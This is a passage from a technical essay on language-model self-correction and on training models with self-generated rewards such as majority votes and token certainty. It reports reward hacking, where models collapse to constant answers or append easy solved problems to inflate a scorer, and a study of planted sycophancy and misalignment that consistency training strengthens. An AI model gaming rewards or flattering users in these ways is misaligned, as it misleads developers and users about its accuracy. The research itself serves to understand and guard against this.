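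Reasoning models have the same problem. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared self-revision in five models with revision by people. On multiple-choice mathematics, revising changed DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 94.8% to 95.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 82.9% to 81.5%. Over ten repeated runs, no model did significantly better by revising than by generating a new answer. All five were worse at predicting a film review's rating after revising. Human annotators improved on both tasks, going from 83.0% to 88.0% in mathematics. Newer GPT-5 models followed the same pattern as the other models.

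Tao and colleagues explain this with information theory. They argue that rereading an answer without outside information can't reduce uncertainty about which answer is right. I think this is too strong. It would hold for an ideal reasoner that had already drawn every conclusion from the question, but a real model can learn something by doing a calculation it skipped the first time.

The best evidence that a second look can correct a model's errors comes from Stav and colleagues, who gave models logical formulas and asked for true-or-false values that satisfy them. Such values are far harder to find than to check, since checking only requires going through the formula. A second look removed about 66% of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On a broader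 reasoning benchmark, the gain was also larger in the parts where answers were easier to verify.

These figures compare two passes with one, so they don't show that reviewing an answer beats spending the same computation on a new attempt.

### Asking again without the earlier answer

Starting a new conversation removes the old answer and everything the model wrote to support it, including anything useful. For GPT-OSS-20B, the benefit clearly outweighs the loss. When Cheng and colleagues had it repeatedly refine its previous solution, its accuracy fell with each round, whereas majority voting over independent solutions made it steadily more accurate. The earlier experiment by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues also supports hiding the first answer, since models were less likely to keep an answer they couldn't see.

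When a model starts over, it loses its earlier reasoning and also has to search for a solution again. *AhaPro* (2026) proposes to separate these two changes by starting from a point where the reasoning has run into a conflict. The design either keeps or drops the earlier reasoning, and independently varies whether the model searches among new candidate solutions.

Repeating the question doesn't help with self-consistent errors, since the model makes them every time.

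### Verifying claims in separate contexts

In Chain-of-Verification, a method that Dhuliawala and colleagues published in 2023, the model writes a draft answer, turns the draft's claims into questions, answers those questions and then revises the draft. In the version most relevant here, it answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft.

The wording of the questions matters too. If a draft gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge, it is better to ask "When did it open?" than "Did it open in 1923?", because the second question puts the wrong year back into the context and gives the model an answer to confirm.

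In the snowballing experiments, GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims in a new session, which suggests why separate prompts can work. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) describes SelfCheck, which applies a similar idea to reasoning by regenerating individual steps and comparing them with the originals. Both methods can catch errors that the draft caused, but not errors that the model makes consistently.

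Checking claims separately also misses errors in how they fit together. Every sentence of an argument can be true while its conclusion doesn't follow, and the more finely a developer divides the text, the less of the argument each check covers. This is a reason to check a claim together with the premises it depends on, though adding context brings back some of the risk that an earlier error will influence the check.

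### Removing wrong turns from the history

Sometimes later work depends on the earlier history, so a developer can't discard all of it or keep only the most recent turns, as in the self-conditioning experiments. Cheng and colleagues tried two more selective methods. In the first, the model rewrites the draft to fix its mistakes and then solves the problem with the new draft in context. In the second, it writes a general strategy before seeing the draft, keeps only the draft's steps that fit the strategy, and then solves the problem.

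Filtering worked better than rewriting on the science questions. Qwen3-32B scored 58.4% with filtered drafts, 27.0% with rewritten drafts and 57.6% without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B scored 43.7%, 33.3% and 47.0% in the same conditions. This is probably because a model rewriting a draft is already influenced by it, whereas the filtering strategy comes from a clean context. On the 21 competition problems, however, GPT-OSS-20B did better with rewriting.

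Both methods at least double the computation, while deleting the draft adds none. They are therefore worth using only where they beat the result without a draft. A draft can help because even a failed attempt can contain useful steps. For Nemotron-32B on those 21 problems, filtering was clearly better, scoring 92.0% compared with 80.4% without a draft.

The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B to ignore a draft once it had found an error. Some training examples joined a correct rejection of a wrong draft to a solution the model had written without seeing any draft. In others, the model checked a correct draft and reused its answer. With a wrong draft in context, accuracy on one small set of competition problems rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% without a draft. On three other sets, accuracy rose by only 2 to 7 points. The trained model also used correct drafts less, so it had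 partly learned to rely less on drafts in general.

### Adding outside evidence

Outside evidence, such as a calculation in code or a retrieved document, can correct even self-consistent errors. But the model usually writes the code and chooses the search terms, so a mistake made before that point can go undetected when the tool is used. For example, a program can correctly calculate the wrong quantity, and a search for a false claim can return pages that repeat it.

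Telling a model only that its answer is wrong helps much less than giving it the missing fact. In *Contextual Drag*, accuracy fell in most cases even when the drafts were correctly labelled. Telling the model where the mistake is may help more. *AhaPro* cites 2024 work by Tyen and colleagues in which models made better corrections when told where the errors were. The *Contextual Drag* results also suggest removing the rejected draft when adding the evidence, rather than keeping both in the context.

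A different model is weaker outside evidence, since it may have learned from much of the same text. Its activations can reveal some repeated errors, as the cross-model probe did, but how much it helps as an editor depends on how capable it is. When Tao and colleagues had five models revise each other's mathematics answers, only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest, improved the others' work broadly. On film ratings, models almost always made each other's answers worse by pulling them towards the ratings they themselves would usually give. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) instead uses a stronger model to write an abstract description of the task, which guides a smaller model's corrections.

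### A wrong subtotal in a long calculation

Suppose a model adds six expenses: 148, 275, 396, 187, 264 and 359. The correct running totals are 148, 423, 819, 1,006, 1,270 and 1,629. At the third step, the model fails to carry a one and writes 423 + 396 = 719. It makes no other mistakes, and its remaining totals are 906, 1,170 and 1,529.

Only one line of the calculation is wrong. The last line, 1,170 + 359 = 1,529, is correct arithmetic, so the token probabilities for the final total may be high. The probability of the 7 in 719 might have been low, but an average over the whole calculation would hide it. The Martingale Score wouldn't identify the mistake either, because it measures a tendency over many questions.

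Now suppose that the model adds correctly but misreads 396 as 369. Its totals are 148, 423, 792, 979, 1,243 and 1,602, and every line is valid. The two mistakes call for different checks:

| Check | Forgotten carry (1,529) | Misread amount (1,602) |
|---|---|---|
| Check only the last addition | Misses it | Misses it |
| Ask in the same context whether the total is right | May miss it | Probably misses it |
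| Redo each addition in a fresh context | Usually catches it | Misses it |
| Repeat the whole task from the receipts | Usually catches it | Catches it if the misreading varies |
| Add the model's list of amounts in code | Catches it | Misses it |
| Have a different model repeat the task | Usually catches it | Catches it unless both misread the amount |

The check in the same context is weak because the final total agrees with the working above it. Kumaran and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bertolazzi and colleagues, which found that small models look for arithmetic errors largely by matching digits. A check of that kind would miss the error because 1,529 appears in both the working and the final total.

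Repeating the whole task is a good way to catch random errors. If each run has an 80% chance of reaching the correct total of 1,629, at least six of ten independent runs will reach it 97% of the time. But if the print is smudged and the model reads 396 as 369 every time, all ten runs can agree on 1,602. Adding the numbers with code gives the same wrong total if the code uses the model's list, because the list contains the misread number.

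The safer way to repair the forgotten carry is to delete everything after 423 and resume from there. If the software only corrects 719 to 819, the context still contains the wrong totals 906, 1,170 and 1,529, and the model may continue from one of them. To find the misread amount, the model has to go back to the receipt, because the additions contain no mistake.

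## Training a model on its own confidence or agreement

Developers can reward a model during reinforcement learning for agreeing with itself or for being certain. A program can calculate either from the model's outputs alone, so nobody has to mark the answers. The model's self-estimate then becomes its training signal, and each update changes the estimate on which the next update depends. This can introduce errors into the weights. Unlike an error in a transcript, which somebody can delete, an error in the weights affects every later conversation, including those that start from a clean context.

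### Rewarding the most common answer

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a model on a test's questions without using the answers, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. They sample 64 responses to each question and use the most common final answer as the label. A response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. They update the model on 32 of the responses, making those with an above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. The updated model generates the next responses, which determine the next labels.

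This training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on 30 problems from a mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on 500 somewhat easier problems. On graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama 3.1 8B gained less, going from 26.8% to 35.0% on average over four tests. The models also became more accurate than their original majority answers. On one test, the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended more than 20 points above that of a majority vote over 16 of its original responses.

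Some of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.9% of the easiest of the 500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. It may have done worse on the easiest problems because its responses ran past the 3,072-token limit or didn't state the answer in a form the program could read. Its responses to those problems averaged 2,339 tokens. After training, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also cites studies in which models improved with meaningless rewards, or because the test questions had been in their training data.

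### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.4 as the capital of Australia and Sydney 0.6. If it answers three times, the majority is wrong with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

Each response is also one of the three votes, so a response of "Sydney" earns the reward if at least one of the other two agrees. The probability of this is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. For "Canberra", it is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The average reward is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76. The formula used earlier for rewards on stated confidence multiplies an answer's probability by the difference between its expected reward and the average. The push towards Sydney is therefore 0.6 × (0.84 − 0.76) = 0.048, and the push towards Canberra is −0.048.

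The error then reinforces itself. Once the probability of Sydney reaches 0.9, the majority is wrong 97.2% of the time. Taking more samples makes the majority wrong more often, because a larger vote more reliably picks the model's most likely answer. With 65 samples, the majority would be wrong about 95% of the time from the start.

If the model instead gives Canberra 0.6 and Sydney 0.4, every figure above applies with the cities exchanged, and the same rule improves accuracy. A developer can't distinguish the two cases by the average reward. As the probability of the favoured answer rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the reward rises from 0.76 to 0.91 in both cases, while accuracy falls from 40% to 10% if the model favours Sydney and rises from 60% to 90% if it favours Canberra. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that, under this reward, the probability of the answer the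 model initially favours converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. For example, a right answer with a probability of 0.2 will usually win a large vote if no wrong answer has a probability above 0.05. The method therefore works best when a model's mistakes vary, and it fails when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

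Zuo and colleagues give a different reason why the method works despite wrong labels. At the start of training on the 30 competition problems, 37% of the labels and 92% of the rewards were correct. When a label is wrong, a wrong response still gets the correct reward of 0 unless it matches that label. The model's wrong responses were mostly scattered over many answers, so most didn't match the label.

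The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds, because most rewards can be correct even when the label is wrong. Suppose two of ten responses give the same wrong answer, one gives the right answer, and seven give seven other wrong answers. The repeated wrong answer becomes the label, but seven of the ten rewards are still correct, because the seven other wrong answers get a reward of 0. The update makes the repeated wrong answer more likely and the right answer less likely. A developer would learn more from the share of responses with a reward of 1 that are right.

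### Rewarding certainty

A vote requires answers that a program can compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward the model's certainty about each token instead. For a response of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, they calculate

C = −(1 / nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ ln( V × pᵢⱼ )

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i. C is 0 if the model considers every token equally likely and rises as the probability concentrates on a few tokens. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61. The score has no upper limit, and it is the same whichever of the two tokens is right.

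The researchers sampled seven responses to each of 7,500 mathematics problems and compared each response's certainty with the average for its group:

advantage = (C − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training on mathematics with different rewards.

| Reward | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Writing code | Predicting a program's output |
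|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Match with the known answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Match with the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

The certainty reward did slightly worse on mathematics and clearly better on code, which wasn't part of the training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reward encourages fuller reasoning because it scores every token rather than only the final answer. A smaller model's score on school mathematics rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, but the model had at first answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of the gain must come from learning to respond coherently.

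Training on certainty also made the model more certain overall, and its certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better than that of a model trained on known answers. In this experiment, the confidence signal remained informative even though training rewarded it. That result is not much use unless it holds over longer training, and other studies give reason to doubt that it does.

### Improvement followed by collapse

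In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers, each taken from 32 responses to a question. They used three sets of mathematics problems for training and measured accuracy on three others. At its best, the trained model was about twice as accurate as the original. On two of the training sets, its peak accuracy matched that of a model trained on the known answers.

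On the third and hardest set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of what training on known answers eventually achieved, then fell sharply just as the reward jumped. The researchers found that the model was now producing nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Training on one of the easier sets for more than two passes ended in a similar collapse.

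The collapsed model's policy is the best possible one for this reward. If it answers "4" to every problem, all 32 responses agree and each gets a reward of 1. A model that works on each problem separately will sometimes give different answers to the same problem and get less reward. The reward improves accuracy as long as solving the problems is the easiest way to become more consistent. Beyond that point, giving a constant answer is easier.

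The certainty reward has a similar loophole, since a model can be nearly certain of every token in a text that has little to do with the question. Rewarding accurate self-reports wouldn't close these loopholes. A model that always outputs "4, and I am 100% sure" describes its answer distribution perfectly, so it would get the highest score for report consistency.

Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse on this scale when they trained a model on only the 30 problems of a test. The model soon gave essentially one answer to each problem, and its accuracy stayed high. Once all the responses to a question agree, each reward equals the average, so the question no longer changes the model. This also happens when the agreed answer is wrong. Sampling such a question again shows full agreement, just as it would if the model knew the answer.

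### When self-generated rewards work

Later studies found the gains harder to reproduce with other models. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 questions per subject. The majority reward helped only models with extra training in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. The certainty reward led to collapse in every setting they tried. This conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' results. The length of training may explain part of the difference, because Rahman and colleagues attribute the failures to prolonged training.

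Their experiment was also easier than what a developer without an answer key would face, because they needed the answers to select the questions. They kept only those that a model had answered correctly between 1 and 15 times out of 16. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes.

Rahman and colleagues looked for a property that separates the models that improve from those that don't. Whether a model's written reasoning supported its final answer, as judged by another model, was a better predictor than how varied its responses were. Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, but it learned less, and it often reached right answers in mathematics through reasoning that didn't justify them. The researchers then trained the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning. After that, the majority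 reward produced substantial gains. Using the same solutions without the reasoning had no such effect.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) found the same decline in three Qwen models by tracking the accuracy of the majority answer, which dropped sharply during training on majority votes. It stayed stable when training also used rephrased versions of the questions as a cross-check. There is still no settled theory of when these methods work, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the lack of a formal account as an obstacle to designing better ones.

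### Mistakes that stay in the training data

A model can also learn from its own answers by ordinary fine-tuning, in rounds. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, started with a model of only 14 million parameters and 2 million correct additions of numbers with up to 16 digits. In each round, the model solved 50,000 problems that were one digit longer, and the researchers added its answers to the training data. The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although nobody had given it a correct example with more than 16 digits. (The numbers were written backwards, which makes carrying easier.)

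Multiplication and finding the shortest path through a maze didn't work this way. The model made too many mistakes on the slightly harder problems, and those mistakes stayed in the data for all later rounds, so the model kept learning to repeat them. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. As a rough illustration, suppose each round keeps all earlier errors and makes 1% of the remaining correct answers wrong. After the 84 rounds from 16 to 100 digits, only 0.99⁸⁴, or 43%, would be right.

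Filtering the answers by length and majority vote was enough for training to work on these tasks, so voting can evidently help training as well as harm it. The model had first learned the correct method from labelled examples, so its errors were more likely to be slips that a vote would remove.

### Faults that consistency training makes worse

A model's outputs can be consistent whether or not they are correct. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven methods that train a model to agree with itself. One fine-tunes the model on the most probable of three responses. Another trains it on its own revised answer. Two others train it to produce the same text or the same activations for a prompt with and without a misleading cue.

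The researchers applied these methods to 108 models (7 to 70 billion parameters) that they had deliberately given one of four faults. Some models exploited loopholes in their tasks (reward hacking), and some gave harmful advice well beyond the narrow subject of their training (emergent misalignment). Some relied on irrelevant cues, and some agreed with users' wrong answers (sycophancy).

| Fault | Runs in which consistency training reduced the fault | Average change, matching activations | Average change, matching text |
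|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Irrelevant cues | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how stable each fault is. Reward hacking takes many forms and breaks down easily, whereas sycophantic replies follow a fixed pattern of validation and praise. Pressure towards consistency therefore removes reward hacking but strengthens sycophancy. As evidence, they report that responses from a small and a large Llama model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model under changing conditions.

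In a control experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on a single response at temperature 0, without choosing among several, and sycophancy barely changed (−0.7 points). Choosing the most probable of three responses raised it by 4.2 points, and revision raised it by 7.8. Selecting by confidence therefore seems to increase sycophancy, though only one method differed significantly from the control in the paired comparison. Reward hacking also fell in the control, so training on the model's own text was enough to reduce it.

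Other researchers had reduced sycophancy with the two methods that use paired prompts. Africa and Mani point out that those models mostly behaved well without the misleading cue, so training spread the good behaviour to prompts with the cue. Their own models were often sycophantic even without the cue. As with the vote on Australia's capital, the training strengthens whatever the model already does most of the time. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in base versions of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed in the chat versions. The training also raised the average score on a separate test of compliance with harmful requests from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

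### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to include questions with known answers. Pres and colleagues recommend optimising consistency together with an ordinary objective L,

L + λ × (consistency)

where λ sets how much consistency counts. A small amount of labelled data may not be enough. Suppose a model that works on each question agrees with its majority 76% of the time and is right 60% of the time, while a constant answer always agrees and is never right. If 10% of the questions have known answers, the constant answer earns 0.90 on average and the working model 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.744. The constant answer stops being the better policy only when the labelled share exceeds about 29%, or when the labelled questions count for more. (Training may not find the constant answer even when it pays better.) Developers who have labels can also score stated confidence against them, which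 removes the reward for certainty in wrong answers.

A penalty for departing from the original model is easier to apply because it needs no known answers. It subtracts β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. Shafayat and colleagues used a β of 0.001, and the model still collapsed. At that setting, a gain of 0.24 in reward outweighs the penalty for any divergence below 240 nats. Zhao and colleagues found that moderate values worked best, since a strong penalty also prevents useful learning. The divergence may be more useful as a warning sign, because it rose sharply just as accuracy began to fall. Neither the penalty nor the warning sign helps if the original model already prefers the wrong answer.

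Filtering removes questions whose labels are probably wrong. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the third of their hardest question set where its answers agreed most, a selection that requires no answer key. The model kept improving over three passes and became about as accurate as one trained on the whole set with known answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) also rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers.

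But a strict threshold still accepts the errors that the model makes most consistently. In the Australia example with Sydney at 0.6, at least eight of ten responses name Sydney 16.7% of the time and Canberra 1.2% of the time. A threshold of eight would reject most votes on this question, but about 93% of the labels it accepted would be wrong. Filtering works because the model is right about most questions with high agreement, but it can't catch the errors when high agreement is on a wrong answer. Catching those requires information from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to correct popular wrong answers before they gain a larger share of the vote in each round.

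Freezing the source of the training signal has had mixed results. When Shafayat and colleagues took all the labels from the original model and never updated them, training stayed stable and did about as well as with changing labels. When Zhao and colleagues froze the model that measures certainty, training failed after about 100 steps, because the model being trained had learned to raise its score by appending an easy, already solved problem to its answer. The results probably differ because a model can match a frozen label only by giving that particular answer, whereas it can raise its score from a frozen scorer with any text that happens to score well.

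Early stopping requires correct answers to only a few questions. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of their hardest set, about 170 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on other tests peaked at almost the same step, so a small sample was enough to avoid the collapse. This check wouldn't reveal faults that the held-out problems don't test, so Africa and Mani advise checking again for problems such as sycophancy after consistency training.

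Developers should track accuracy on held-out questions alongside agreement, since agreement rises in both good and bad runs. A developer who later wants to use agreement as a measure of confidence also has to count the wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 held-out questions right before training, and 5 of its 40 errors are unanimous. After training, it gets 70 right, but 25 of its 30 errors are unanimous. Accuracy has improved, but a system that accepts every unanimous answer now accepts 25 errors instead of 5.
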